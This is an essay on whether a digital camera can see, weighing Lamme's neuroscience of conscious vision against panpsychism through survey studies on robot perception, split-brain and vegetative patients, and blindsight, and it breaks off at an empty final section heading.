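# Can a Camera See? Artificial Sensors, Experience and Panpsychism

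## The camera example and the two answers to it

A digital camera turns light into a stored image, and many cameras can also detect faces in it. Whether a camera sees anything, in the sense that a person does, is a question for the philosophy of mind and the neuroscience of consciousness. The usual answer is no, but panpsychism, the view that experience is a basic and widespread feature of the physical world, allows the answer to be yes.

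*The Crack of Dawn* (2015), a paper by the neuroscientist Victor Lamme on the boundary between unconscious visual processing and conscious vision, compares a camera with a human observer. A camera sets its own focus and exposure. It frames a face on the screen, writes the person's name below it, and can delay the shot until everybody smiles. With a computer attached, it recognizes objects and reads handwriting, and surveillance cameras detect suspicious movements in a crowd better than night guards do. Yet Lamme wrote that the camera does not see, whereas he does and the night guard usually does too.

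The example is useful because the camera outperforms the guard. If the guard saw and the camera did not because the guard was better at spotting intruders, engineers could close that gap, and by Lamme's account they already have. Lamme has at least a vague idea of how his brain lets him recognize a visitor, read the visitor's mood and take the cup of coffee the visitor hands him, but he cannot explain why he sees all this while he does it.

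Lamme takes back much of his claim about the camera in a footnote. He writes that "we assume" the camera does not see, and that this intuition is the starting point for trying to explain consciousness. Anyone who drops it "easily slides into pan-psychism", which he calls a viable option, since "it could be that the camera does see, yet cannot 'tell' us." He adds that the arguments in the rest of his paper seem to suggest that it does not see. He was about as careful in a talk the year before, saying only that "we generally do not assume" that cameras have conscious sensations of the photos they take. The Cognitive Neuroscience Society covered the talk in *Why Do People, But Not Cameras, Consciously See?* (2014).

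Lamme's experimental case does not rely on the camera being blind, a premise that would make his argument circular. He compares people who describe what they see with people in whom he takes visual experience to be absent (under anaesthesia, for instance, or when a second image masks the first), and he looks for what differs in their brains. To conclude that the camera is blind, he needs the further claim that whatever separates conscious from unconscious vision in humans also separates things that see from things that do not. A panpsychist can reject that claim and say that the experiments show which processes contribute to a person's experience, but leave open whether other processes have some experience of their own.

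### How a digital camera works

The lens projects an image onto a sensor, a chip with a grid of millions of photodiodes. Each photodiode is a small piece of semiconductor in which light frees electrons. The electrons collect there during the exposure, and their total charge is proportional to the light that hit the photodiode, until it is full. Light that falls elsewhere on the sensor has almost no effect on that charge.

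A readout circuit then measures the charges. Most cameras today use CMOS sensors, in which each pixel has its own transistors to turn the charge into a voltage and amplify it, and the circuit reads the grid row by row. The older charge-coupled device, or CCD, shifts the charges from cell to cell until they reach an amplifier at the edge of the chip. In both designs, a converter turns each voltage into a number. A bare photodiode does not distinguish colours, so manufacturers usually lay a mosaic of red, green and blue filters over the grid. Each pixel then records one colour, and a processor estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels.

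The same processor may run a face detector, a program that computes a score from the numbers in a region of the picture. The score is high when the region has patterns typical of faces, and if it passes a threshold, the program draws a frame around the region. Another program can compare the framed region with stored faces and print a name.

In his 2014 talk, Lamme likened this arrangement to human vision. Pixels sample the image as photoreceptors do (the Cognitive Neuroscience Society mistakenly places these in the visual cortex rather than the retina), and both camera and brain have further systems for faces and expressions. Lamme stressed that a camera's pixels and modules work independently, whereas the corresponding parts of the brain act on each other when a person consciously sees. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi had already used the camera to make the same point, arguing that cutting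 its pixels apart would change nothing for any of them.

That is clearly true of the sensor but less clearly true of the whole device, because the processor combines the values of many pixels to estimate colours and find faces. Theories of consciousness differ on whether this is the kind of combination that matters for experience, and the question can't be settled from the wiring diagram alone.

### Three senses of "see"

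English speakers say that a camera saw the thief, and nobody takes them for panpsychists. The verb covers at least three things.

"Seeing" can mean detecting, categorizing or having a visual experience. A device detects light if its state changes reliably with the light that reaches it, as happens in a single photodiode or in photographic film. A camera with a face detector also categorizes, because it sorts its input into classes such as face and not face. Lamme argues that even people can categorize without any experience, though categorization feels central to seeing, and cites patients with damage to the visual cortex who can sort shapes that they say they do not see. The third sense, having a visual experience, is conscious seeing. The night guard sees in all three senses when awake.

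Lamme and his imagined panpsychist opponent disagree only about whether the camera consciously sees. Lamme grants that it can detect and categorize a great deal, and the panpsychist has no reason to dispute the engineering. The two could agree on the camera's output for every scene and still give opposite answers, so neither a better face detector nor a more exact test of the existing one would settle the matter.

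The philosopher David Chalmers made much the same distinction. According to *Deanthropomorphising NLP*, he includes the ability to discriminate signals from the environment among the "easy problems" of consciousness, along with the control of behaviour and the focusing of attention. The "hard problem" is how and why an organism experiences anything at all. Lamme thinks we can say something about cameras without solving the hard problem first. He argues that some functions and neural processes are more closely associated with seeing than others, and that we should start by finding them. He hopes the gap between process and experience will then close by itself.

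### Experience, access and report

The dominant definition in contemporary analytic philosophy is that a thing has experience if and only if there is something it is like to be that thing. The phrase comes from Thomas Nagel, whose example was a bat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Panpsychism* counts any kind of experience, "no matter how basic". Experience in this sense requires no thought, language or self-awareness. A camera's lack of thoughts about its pictures therefore does not rule out that it has experience.

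Conscious seeing requires more than experience. Suppose there is something it is like to be a camera, but it is exactly the same whether the lens cap is on or off. The camera would have experience but would still be blind. For the reply in Lamme's footnote to be true as he words it, the camera's experience would have to vary with the scene, so that pointing it at a red wall rather than a face changed what it is like to be the camera. A panpsychist who wants to say that the camera sees needs to explain this variation, in addition to giving her reasons for thinking that matter has experience.

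Access is the availability of information for reasoning, memory, action and speech. Researchers disagree about whether experience can occur without it. In *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness*, Mudrik, Boly and colleagues (2025) set out the positions taken in a public debate in 2022. Stanislas Dehaene argued for the global neuronal workspace theory. According to him, information becomes conscious when a widely distributed system of neurons selects it, amplifies it and broadcasts it across the brain, making it available to otherwise separate processes. The ability to report the information is one marker of this global availability. Lamme argued for the recurrent processing theory, according to which signals that return to earlier visual areas, or pass between units within an area, are enough for experience, regardless of attention, access or response.

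The disagreement is about information that the brain could use but is not using. *The methodological puzzle* quotes Dehaene and his colleague Lionel Naccache, who distinguish information that is permanently inaccessible, information that is in contact with the workspace and would become conscious if the person attended to it, and information that the workspace has mobilized. Defenders of the access hypothesis hold that only mobilized information is conscious. Critics such as Lamme think that a person may also experience information that is in contact with the workspace but not mobilized.

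A report is any sign by which a subject indicates what it experiences, such as words, a button press or an eye movement. Because this definition requires a subject, "cannot tell us" is a less simple condition than it sounds. A camera already prints names under faces, and a programmer could make it print "I see a face" with a few lines of code. That sentence would be a report only if the camera had an experience and the sentence indicated it. But the program explains the sentence equally well whether or not the camera experiences anything. Ordinary cameras don't print such sentences, but whether a camera prints them is no evidence of whether it sees.

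Lamme cannot answer the panpsychist by pointing out that a camera does not report seeing anything, because he considers the ability to report an experience irrelevant to consciousness, just as swimming is irrelevant to whether a dolphin is a fish. Dehaene is better placed to answer. If consciousness is global availability, then an image that only a few fixed routines can use is not an experience, and there is little for the phrase "sees but cannot tell" to describe. (He allows that engineers could in principle build the required architecture into a machine, so his verdict would apply to ordinary cameras and not to all devices.) Because Lamme separates experience from access, the panpsychist's reply remains coherent on his view, and he has to defeat it on other grounds. He appeals to the interactions among neurons that he finds in conscious vision.

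### Two versions of panpsychism

Panpsychism is literally the doctrine that everything has a mind, but Chalmers (2013) observes in *Panpsychism and Panprotopsychism* that people who call themselves panpsychists need not believe that the Eiffel Tower or the city of Canberra has one. Chalmers uses the word to mean that some fundamental physical entities are conscious, so that there is something it is like to be, for example, any quark or any photon. This view, fundamental panpsychism, implies nothing about whether larger objects are conscious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a rock whose fundamental parts have mental properties although the rock has none. Universal panpsychism is the stronger view that every physical object, including a camera, has its own experience. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Panpsychism* describes philosophers who attribute a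 mind-like quality to every object, every part of an object and every system of objects, and states that most panpsychists in history held that all things have minds. Recent analytic philosophers usually mean the fundamental version.

Separating the two versions of panpsychism makes the slippery slope in Lamme's footnote look less convincing. On the fundamental version, every photon that enters the lens might have some minute experience while the camera has none, so panpsychism does not imply that cameras see. The claim that cameras have experience does not imply panpsychism either, because someone might attribute experience to a camera because of the computations it performs and deny it to quarks and rocks.

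Lamme presumably expects a slide towards panpsychism because it is hard to stop at the camera. Someone who accepts that the camera sees, without asking for any sign of it, has no obvious reason to deny experience to a single photodiode or a thermostat. Lamme returned to this worry in *Challenges for theories of consciousness* (2018), where he describes panpsychism as "the notion that all beings or even lifeless objects have conscious experience", which is close to the universal version. He finds that many current theories of consciousness seem to imply a high degree of panpsychism, and asks whether to accept this result or look for a missing ingredient that would put a lower bound on which beings and devices have experience.

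Chalmers does not reject the view for being strange. He concedes that there is not much direct evidence for it, but thinks there is not much against it either, because it is so hard to detect whether systems other than oneself are conscious. The camera is a fair test of how far that difficulty extends, since engineers know exactly how it works and can change any part of it. The remaining questions are whether a camera has experience, particularly visual experience, and what a panpsychist would have to give up if it has none.

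## What people say about whether machines see

Lamme's "we assume" is a claim about other people's opinions as well as about cameras. The claim about opinions is roughly right for philosophers. The National Humanities Center's *Qualitative Experience in Machines* (2009) states that few philosophers doubt the felt quality of human experience, while many doubt or flatly deny that robots and computers could have any. They often state the denial as an intuition and only occasionally argue for it. Experimental philosophers, who use surveys to test what philosophers take to be common sense, have asked whether other people share this intuition.

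### The robot that saw red

In *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, the philosophers Sytsma and Machery (2010) gave each respondent one short story about either Jimmy, a simple robot, or Timmy, an undergraduate. Wyrwa (2022) summarizes the stories in *Does the Folk Concept of Phenomenal Consciousness Exist?* Jimmy or Timmy is given a red, a blue and a green box and has to put the red one in front of the door. In one version he does so, and respondents were asked, "Did Jimmy [or Timmy] see red?" In the other, the red box gives him an electric shock, he does not try to move it again, and respondents were asked whether he felt pain. They answered on a scale from 1 ("clearly no") through 4 ("not sure") to 7 ("clearly yes"). In a later version of the story, printed by Sytsma in *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind*, Jimmy has wheels, two grasping arms and a video camera,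 so any seeing he does is through the camera.

After exclusions, the sample consisted of 372 philosophers and 231 other people, all recruited through a website. "Philosopher" here broadly means anyone with some graduate training in philosophy or a past or current undergraduate major in it. Counting only those with graduate training did not change the results. Between 84 and 100 philosophers and between 52 and 62 others answered each question. Their mean ratings were as follows.

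| Question | Philosophers | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Did the student see red? | 5.90 | 5.98 |
| Did the student feel pain? | 6.44 | 6.15 |
| Did the robot see red? | 3.48 | 5.15 |
| Did the robot feel pain? | 2.02 | 2.54 |

Philosophers said the robot neither saw red nor felt pain, while non-philosophers said it saw red but did not feel pain. Seeing red and feeling pain are both standard examples of experience, so anyone who sorted mental states by whether there is something it is like to have them should treat the two alike. Sytsma and Machery concluded that ordinary people do not sort mental states this way.

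The philosophers' denial was also weaker than Lamme's wording suggests. Their mean rating for the robot seeing red was half a point below "not sure", and the standard deviation of 1.94 means individual answers must have varied a good deal. They denied much more firmly that the robot felt pain. Unlike Lamme's camera, though, the robot, Jimmy, moves about and carries out an instruction, and people might well give lower ratings to a camera on a tripod.

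The result has held up. A large replication project in experimental philosophy repeated this study and 39 others, and Wyrwa reports that non-philosophers were again more willing than philosophers to say that the robot saw red. Sytsma and Machery also tried to make respondents think harder, either by giving them a short test of whether they override their first answers or by printing the story so badly that they had to read slowly. Most still said that the robot saw the colour of the box, which was now blue because a few people had taken "see red" to mean being angry. Sytsma and Ozdemir (2019), in *No Problem*, extended the study across cultures. They asked some respondents whether the robot was "experiencing red" or "experiencing pain", and found the same pattern.

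### What "saw" meant to the respondents

This evidence doesn't support the panpsychist's case if respondents meant only that the robot Jimmy detected the colour, because Lamme would say the same of his camera. Brian Fiala, Adam Arico and Shaun Nichols suspected that people said the robot saw the colour because they had no other way to say that it processed information. They let respondents tick every statement that seemed right from a list: Jimmy detected green, saw green, located the green box, identified the green box. For the robot, 7 of 25 respondents (28%) ticked "saw green", compared with 16 of 28 (57%) for the student.

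Sytsma found the figures for the student, Timmy, suspicious. Timmy is a normal human being who picks out a green box without difficulty, yet barely half the respondents agreed that he saw green, and exactly half that he detected it. Something in the list of options seemed to deter people from agreeing. Some options named a colour and others a box, and "detected" always came first. Sytsma corrected these features step by step in four new studies with 85 to 127 respondents each. The share who said that Jimmy saw rose from 42% in the first study to a clear majority in the last, which no longer included "detected".

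That last step is weak support for his view, because it removes the plainest way of saying what his critics think people meant, even though "located" and "identified" stayed on the list. Sytsma also suggests that people may treat "detect" and "see" as synonyms in this setting. This would explain why they tick only one of the two, but it comes close to conceding the objection, because if "saw" means no more to them than "detected", their answer isn't about experience. His better reply is that respondents in the original study also explained their ratings, and few said they were only describing how the robot processed information. He defended the original conclusion again in *Experiencers and the Ambiguity Objection* (2018). That conclusion may be right even if the critics are right about the word, since people who lack the philosophers' notion of experience would have no reason to distinguish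 the two readings of "saw".

Asking about "experiencing red" does not settle the matter either. In their first paper, Sytsma and Machery had already rejected this kind of test, arguing that an experience, in ordinary English, is a significant encounter, such as meeting a bear in the woods. In *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness*, Reuter thinks the problem is more general, because everyday English has no word for what philosophers mean. The word "consciousness" appears about 21,000 times in a large corpus of American English, but about 13,000 of these uses come from academic articles and scientific blogs, and elsewhere the word often just means being awake.

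The obvious remedy is to explain the philosophers' notion to respondents first, as Peressini (2014) did in *Blurring Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*. Peressini told them that people are "experiencers", with an inner life, while thermostats, burglar alarms and bread machines are not, although they monitor conditions around them and respond at the right times. Wyrwa objects that such a study measures how people apply a concept they have just learned. The problem is worse for the question about cameras, because someone who has just been told that a burglar alarm has no inner life knows what to answer about a surveillance camera. It seems hard to explain the notion without using the disputed case as an example.

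The surveys show that people readily say a robot with a camera "sees", but not that they think it has experiences, let alone that it does. Reuter says explicitly that such research does not aim to confirm or refute theories of consciousness. Wyrwa argues that it has not even established whether ordinary people have the concept of consciousness, because nobody has worked out in enough detail what would count as a sign of having it.

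### Which cues move the answers

Surveys are better at showing what people's answers depend on. Sytsma and Machery also asked whether the robot Jimmy smelled things. Its mean rating was 5.31, clearly on the "yes" side, for isoamyl acetate, a chemical unfamiliar to the respondents, but only 4.11 for banana and 4.15 for vomit. They proposed that people don't attribute pleasant or unpleasant states to a robot. On this account, people say a robot sees red because seeing red is neutral, and they more readily say it smells an unfamiliar chemical than banana or vomit.

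Sytsma later replaced this explanation with a simpler one, that people take colours to be in objects and pains to be in bodies. They therefore think there is red on the box for Jimmy to see, but no pain in the metal for Jimmy to feel. If this is right, the respondents never considered what happens inside the robot when it looks at the box. The evidence that people think of colours this way is mixed. Reuter describes a study in which a human and an alien disagree about whether a tomato is red, and only 47% of respondents said that one of them must be right. In a later study by other researchers, 72% gave answers of that kind.

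What a thing is made of also affects whether people say it has sensations. In *On the Matter of Robot Minds*, McLaughlin and Rose (2018) described robots of silicon and steel that were disposed to behave exactly as certain familiar living beings do. Respondents largely denied the robots the sensations they attributed to the living beings. This weakens an inference Sytsma and Machery drew in the first robot study. They reasoned that if people answer differently about two agents that behave alike, they must be attending to experience, but people may instead be attending to what the agents are made of.

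Faces have a less consistent effect. McLaughlin and Rose note that eyes, faces, humanlike voices and lifelike movement influence our gut reactions to robots, so we react differently to a machine that seems to look into our eyes than to a tablet that gives the same answers. Yet when Sytsma and Machery gave Jimmy an on-screen face with changing expressions, people's considered answers were still that it saw blue and felt no pain. Habits of speech may matter too. A reader of a blog post on cameras asked why people say that a camera sees but not that a tape recorder hears, although the two machines do much the same job.

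Opinion about machines may also be changing as people spend time with conversational AI systems. *Behaviourism's Revenge*, an essay on relationships between humans and AI, asks whether consciousness science should rethink its assumptions if a growing number of people regard AI consciousness as part of their lived experience. A change of opinion about these systems need not extend to cameras, which don't hold conversations.

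These cues could mislead people about unfamiliar animals. A scallop has dozens of small eyes along the edge of its shell, but it has no face and mostly lies still. Someone who went by faces and lively behaviour might well call it blind, but a zoologist would not accept that as a finding about scallops. Intuition may fail even for familiar animals. Reuter notes that researchers have used survey evidence to argue that people do not attribute conscious states to duplicated hamsters. If the copy is physically identical to the original, any theory on which experience depends on physical make-up implies that the copy has whatever experience the original has, and people who deny this are wrong.

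### What the intuition is worth

The intuition that a camera is blind is evidence of its blindness only if people would be less likely to have it if the camera could see. In terms of probability, the ratio

P(people call the camera blind | it has no experience) / P(people call the camera blind | it has experience)

would have to be greater than 1, and it is hard to see why it should be. A camera that experienced every scene, but had the same circuits as an ordinary one, would produce the same output, and people would form the same opinion of it. The ratio would then be 1, and the intuition would leave the odds unchanged. This does not assume that experience is independent of circuits. It is enough that most people who call cameras blind know very little about their circuits, and that nobody has established which circuits, if any, go with experience.

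The same reasoning does not undermine the belief that other people see, because that belief rests on more than intuition. Each of us knows from our own case that a certain kind of brain and behaviour goes with experience, and other people are like us in both respects. A camera is much less like us, so we have less reason to think that it sees. But that is not a reason to think that it does not see. Such a reason would have to show that the camera lacks something experience requires, and the argument would then no longer depend on the intuition.

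The philosopher John Wilkins objected to the intuition on similar grounds. In *What it is like to be a digital camera* (2010), he says it is question-begging to answer that cameras have no felt experience because they are the wrong kind of thing. He is not a panpsychist, however. He argues that a complete formal description of the scene from the camera's position leaves out nothing about what it is like to be the camera. He thinks humans are also physical recording systems, only more complex, and concludes that they have no irreducible felt qualities either. Few people will accept that conclusion, but his argument shows that treating cameras and people alike does not by itself lead to panpsychism.

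There is a good case for starting from the intuition all the same. Suppose someone proposes that every device that stores an image sees. The natural way to object is to name a device that stores an image and does not see, and this works only if both sides accept the example. If nothing counted as a clear case of blindness, no proposal of this kind could ever fail. Starting from such cases does not commit anyone to keeping them. Naturalists once counted whales as fish, and they could correct the list only because they had one. (The computer scientist Scott Aaronson later relied on supposedly clear negative cases against Tononi's theory, and Tononi refused to accept them.)

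A universal panpsychist, however, denies that cameras are blind. If a researcher assumes that they are, and prefers one theory to another because it implies this, she can't use the theory as evidence against someone who thinks that cameras see. A fundamental panpsychist doesn't have this objection, since she may well agree that cameras are blind. She can also accept that the intuition is common. Wyrwa quotes Philip Goff, who defends panpsychism, as writing that almost everyone believes there is nothing it is like to be a rock or a planet.

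The surveys also give panpsychists some reason to worry. *Empirical Evidence Against Phenomenal Theses* (Ozdemir, 2022) argues that philosophers defend two claims, that phenomenal consciousness exists and that it resists physical explanation, mainly by appealing to intuitions they take to be widespread, and that the evidence suggests these intuitions are not. Many panpsychists start from the same two claims. They can reply that they know of their own experience directly, whatever a survey finds, whereas nobody has that kind of knowledge about a camera. This reply works for the first claim but not the second, because having an experience does not tell anyone whether physics could explain it.

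An inquiry can also use people as examples of not seeing, as Lamme does with anaesthesia. A panpsychist can agree that a patient under deep anaesthesia does not see the lamp above the operating table, even if she thinks the patient's neurons have some tiny experience of their own.

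## Patients who see without saying so, and patients who respond without seeing

Lamme supposes in a footnote that something could see but be unable to tell anyone. Some neurological patients seem to be in roughly that position. Others correctly answer questions about things they say they do not see, which is closer to how most people think of a camera. In both groups, researchers have had to decide how far to trust patients' reports of their own experience.

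### Split-brain patients

Since the 1940s, surgeons have treated some severe epilepsies by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two hemispheres of the brain. The patients feel unchanged afterwards and behave normally in company, so any effect on their vision shows up only in special experiments.

Signals from the left half of the visual field go to the right hemisphere, which controls the left hand. Signals from the right half go to the left hemisphere, which controls the right hand and, in most people, speech. In the experiment, the patient looks at a dot, and the experimenter flashes a picture to one side of it, too briefly for the patient's eyes to move there. If the picture is on the right, the patient names it. If it is on the left, he says he saw nothing, but his left hand can draw the object or pick it out from several others. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis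 and colleagues, 2020), a review written jointly by researchers on both sides of the current dispute, describes a patient known as Joe. When the word "Texas" appeared on his left, his left hand drew a cowboy hat, and he had no idea why. Lamme asks whether we should believe what the patient's hand does or what he says.

The traditional answer is to believe both, and to conclude that each hemisphere has its own stream of experience but only one can talk. Volz, Hillyard and colleagues defend this view in *Unifying control over the body* (2018) by listing what the right hemisphere can do without the speaking hemisphere's knowledge. It can match a picture to a word or to something related in meaning, remember the picture, and start an appropriate movement. They find it hard to believe that all this happens without experience. Lamme would want more evidence than that, since he thinks a lot of sophisticated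 categorization happens unconsciously.

Volz and colleagues also cite experiments in which the hemispheres worked in parallel. In one, patients searched an array of shapes for a target about twice as fast when the array was spread over both halves of the visual field as when it was all in one half. People with an intact corpus callosum were no faster when the array was divided. This is good evidence that two processes ran independently, but it does not show that an experience accompanied each of them.

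If the traditional reading is right, the right hemisphere sees but cannot say so, which makes it the closest human parallel to the panpsychist's camera. In another experiment with Joe, however, the experimenters flashed a digit on his left and had him guess it aloud, while his left hand pointed up or down to correct him until he reached the right number. Pointing can be a report just as speech can, so the right hemisphere lacks speech but not every means of reporting.

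### One perceiver or two

Yair Pinto and colleagues, including Lamme, challenged the traditional reading in *Split brain* (2017). They tested two patients after surgery had completely cut the corpus callosum, varying where the stimulus appeared and whether the patient answered with the left hand, with the right hand or in words. Both patients could report a stimulus anywhere in the visual field, and they recognized its location, orientation and identity well above chance. The way they answered made no difference, even when they were highly confident. They failed only when they had to compare a stimulus on the left with one on the right. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation divides perception but leaves a single conscious perceiver.

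De Haan and colleagues suggest that patients in the early studies who said they saw "nothing" on the left may have meant that they could not identify or name what they saw. If so, this would remove the standard example of seeing without saying so.

Volz and colleagues reply that information could have passed between two separate perceivers. Some connections below the cortex survive the operation and may carry rough information about where a stimulus is. Either hemisphere may also be able to steer either arm in a simple pointing task. One hemisphere can also cue the other, for instance through tiny movements of the eyes or face that an observer would miss. An earlier patient, LB, could name digits from 2 to 9 that experimenters flashed on his left, but he took longer for larger digits. He explained that he counted silently until a number "stood out".

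In *Visual integration across fixation*, Pinto, Villa and colleagues (2023) doubt that cueing explains their results. They argue that patients don't need to develop such tricks, because they can move their eyes in daily life, and that a cue probably carries at most one bit, enough to choose between two alternatives. LB's performance counts against the second argument. Picking one of eight equally likely digits takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and he managed it by taking more time, so this kind of cueing should lengthen reaction times. The 2017 study found no significant delay when patients pointed, but Volz and colleagues complain that it gave no reaction times for the spoken answers, where cueing matters most. They also describe the results differently, saying that location crossed between the hemispheres but identity did not, whereas *Split brain* reports that both did.

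The 2023 study also makes the confidence ratings harder to interpret. One of the two original patients, DDC, had to say whether two shapes were the same or different. When both shapes were in the same half of the visual field, he did better than chance and was highly confident on 21% of trials. When there was one shape in each half, he performed at chance but was highly confident on 52% of trials, and he said this version was much easier. Pinto and colleagues take this as a sign that he experiences one complete visual field and does not notice that the automatic comparison has failed. They may be right, but the result also shows that DDC can be highly confident when he lacks the information he needs, and the 2017 argument used confidence to measure awareness.

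More recent patients fit the older picture. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of three people after a complete cut. One, TJ, correctly stated how many fingers the experimenter held up on all three trials on her right and on none of three on her left. When the experimenter touched one of her fingers, she indicated the matching spot on the other hand correctly in 4 of 30 trials, about what guessing would give, but indicated the touched spot with the same hand correctly in all 26. Yet she insisted that she felt nothing when the experimenter put an object in her left hand.

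The touch results are convincing for TJ, but much of the rest depends on a few trials. Another patient, NR, counted fingers correctly on four of five trials on the right and two of five on the left. Time since surgery may matter too. Bekir and colleagues tested their three patients between six months and three years after the operation, but the patients in the 2017 study had lived with a divided brain for many years and could have learned to compensate.

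More data of this kind may not settle how many perceivers there are. Schechter and Bayne (2021), in *Consciousness after split-brain surgery*, distinguish being one agent from having one unified experience. A patient who responds equally well with either hand may be one agent, though this depends on how the responses are produced. But if he cannot compare two shapes that he supposedly sees together, it is hard to call his experience fully unified. De Haan and colleagues also conclude that the evidence is insufficient, and take seriously the possibility that the hemispheres share some experiences and not others.

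The dispute matters less for the camera than for theories of the self. Both sides agree that the patient has experience, but they disagree about whether he is unable to speak about part of it. If he is, experience does not require speech. Otherwise, the panpsychist needs an example of unreported experience other than the split brain.

### A patient who could not respond at all

De Haan and colleagues propose asking each hemisphere to choose one of four options and signal its choice by imagining a particular activity, which a brain scanner could detect separately on each side. They adapted this idea from work with patients in a vegetative state, who have periods of wakefulness but show no outward sign of awareness.

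In 2006, Owen, Coleman and colleagues described one such patient in *Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State*. She was 23 and had been unresponsive for five months after a severe brain injury, according to *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury*. The researchers put her in a scanner that tracks changes in blood flow and asked her to imagine playing tennis, and at other times to imagine walking through the rooms of her home. *The Potential Role of fNIRS in Evaluating Levels of Consciousness* reports that imagining tennis activated the supplementary motor area, which helps to plan movements, and that imagining the walk activated a group of areas including the parahippocampal gyrus, which is involved in recognizing places. The researchers could not distinguish her activity from that of healthy volunteers given the same instructions, and concluded that she was aware.

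Critics have questioned that conclusion. *Does any aspect of mind survive brain damage* points out that the words might have set off the activity automatically. The Psychologist reported that Lionel Naccache asked why a conscious patient with intact motor pathways made no deliberate movement. His question is fair, but it assumes that anyone who can intend a movement can also start it, and a brain injury might separate the two abilities. An automatic response is harder to rule out with a single patient. In a later study, four of 23 vegetative patients produced consistent activity on command. *The Clinical Utility of fMRI for Identifying Covert Awareness* cites an estimate that up to 20% of patients who seem entirely vegetative may be aware.

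If the researchers are right, this patient had experience for five months without anyone at her bedside being able to tell, which makes her a better example for the panpsychist than Joe. But the experiment tested whether she understood and imagined things, not whether she saw, so it is an example of hidden experience in general rather than hidden vision. She was also unable to report only until somebody found a way to ask, because her brain activity served as a report when she followed the instruction.

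### Blindsight

The primary visual cortex, at the back of the brain, is the first cortical area to receive most signals from the eyes. Damage to it on one side leaves a person blind in the opposite half of the visual field. *A Scientific Approach to Conscious Experience, Introspection, and Unconscious Processing* credits Pöppel, Held and Frost with first showing that such patients can still locate stimuli in the blind area if persuaded to guess. Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues named the ability blindsight.

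Researchers measure blindsight with forced choice. The experimenter presents a stimulus in the blind area and makes the patient choose between two answers, even if he insists that he saw nothing. Someone who guesses at random between two shapes gets 20 or more out of 30 right only about 5% of the time, so a patient who regularly scores that high must be using information from the stimulus.

*Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* describes tests of DB, Weiskrantz's best-known patient. When asked to move his eyes to where a light might have flashed, DB did only slightly better than chance. When he reached for the place with a finger, he was clearly accurate, especially with larger stimuli. He could also tell an X from an O and a horizontal line from a vertical one well above chance, and again did better when they were larger.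 Wiens (2008), in *Concepts of visual consciousness and their measurement*, reports that patients of this kind locate flashes accurately, but say there was no flash if the experimenter allows that answer.

A camera with a classifier works in much the same way. The programmer supplies the classes, face and not face, as the experimenter supplies X and O. The patient's "X" is a guess, and no more a report of an experience than the name on the camera's screen is. Wiens uses the comparison directly, arguing that successful discrimination cannot prove experience because machines discriminate "without apparent phenomenal consciousness". (A panpsychist will notice the word "apparent".)

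The comparison is not exact. Some patients do feel that something happened in the blind area, though they say the feeling was not visual. Researchers call this type II blindsight, and use type I for cases where patients deny any awareness. The ability also does not always depend on prompting. *Unconscious knowledge* mentions a patient who walked around obstacles without being asked to guess where they were. Robot vacuum cleaners also avoid obstacles, so the parallel extends from cameras to machines that move.

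### Is blindsight weak conscious vision?

The philosopher Ian Phillips argues that people with blindsight do see, but so poorly and strangely that they don't call it seeing. *The nature of blindsight* sets out this view, on which patients are very cautious about saying that they saw something. Signal detection theory, a standard mathematical account of such decisions, shows how this caution could lead them to deny seeing things they do see.

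Suppose that on each trial the patient's visual system produces an internal signal of varying strength. After a flash its average strength is 1, after a blank it is 0, and in both cases the standard deviation is 1. The difference between the averages, measured in standard deviations, is the patient's sensitivity, d′, which here is 1. When the experimenter asks whether there was a flash, the patient says yes only if the signal exceeds some criterion. If a cautious patient sets it at 2.5, she says yes after a flash with probability

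P(Z > 2.5 − 1) ≈ 0.07,

where Z is a standard normal variable. Now suppose the experimenter shows a flash and a blank one after the other, and asks which was the flash. The patient only needs to pick the stronger of two signals, so the criterion plays no part, and she is right with probability

Φ(d′/√2) = Φ(0.71) ≈ 0.76,

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. She denies 93% of the flashes and still gets 76% of the forced choices right, although the same signal lies behind both answers. The numbers are invented, but they show that a patient's "no" need not mean that nothing reached her. Whether she has a faint experience when the signal falls below her criterion is a further question, which the mathematics leaves open.

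Some patients' answers depend on how researchers ask. According to *The nature of blindsight*, some do better when asked to report being "aware" of a stimulus than when asked to report "seeing" it. In *Seeing without Seeing?*, Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008) first reproduced the usual signs of blindsight in a patient called GR, then found evidence in a third experiment that her vision in the blind area was conscious but severely degraded. In *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016) tested a patient called SL, whose left primary visual cortex was completely destroyed, on orientation, colour, contrast and motion. She seemed to have either blindsight or poor conscious sight, depending on the measure of awareness.

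*From Cortical Blindness to Conscious Visual Perception* collects evidence against the view that blindsight is just faint normal vision. On that view, the blind side should never do better than the good side, but with certain stimuli it has. A stronger stimulus should also help, yet higher contrast made performance in the blind area worse in an exclusion task, in which a person has to avoid the response that the stimulus suggests. The stimulus seems to have pushed the patient towards an answer that he could not deliberately hold back. Finally, the calculation above derives both kinds of answer from one value of d′, but performance in forced choice and in detection differs in blindsight in a way that it does not in normal vision. A cautious criterion is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

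These results are a serious problem for the idea that blindsight is normal vision at reduced contrast. They are less of a problem for Phillips, who thinks the patients' vision is degraded in quality as well as strength, so he can expect it to behave unusually. But the more unusual he allows it to be, the less he can rely on its likeness to ordinary sight to argue that it is conscious. Blindsight probably covers several conditions. Surviving islands of primary visual cortex explain what some patients can do, but other patients have blindsight with no working primary visual cortex.

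Lamme needs at least some blindsight patients to lack conscious vision, because he treats blindsight as one of the clearest examples of its absence. He accepts these patients' denials that they see, but not those of split-brain patients, because he thinks nothing prevents a blindsight patient from reporting a visual experience. On Phillips's account, patients do face an obstacle, because they are reluctant to call what they have seeing. If Phillips is right about all of these patients, a camera would be no more likely to see, but Lamme would lose his best human model of one and have to rely on other cases, such as images that a second image masks.

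### From patients to cameras

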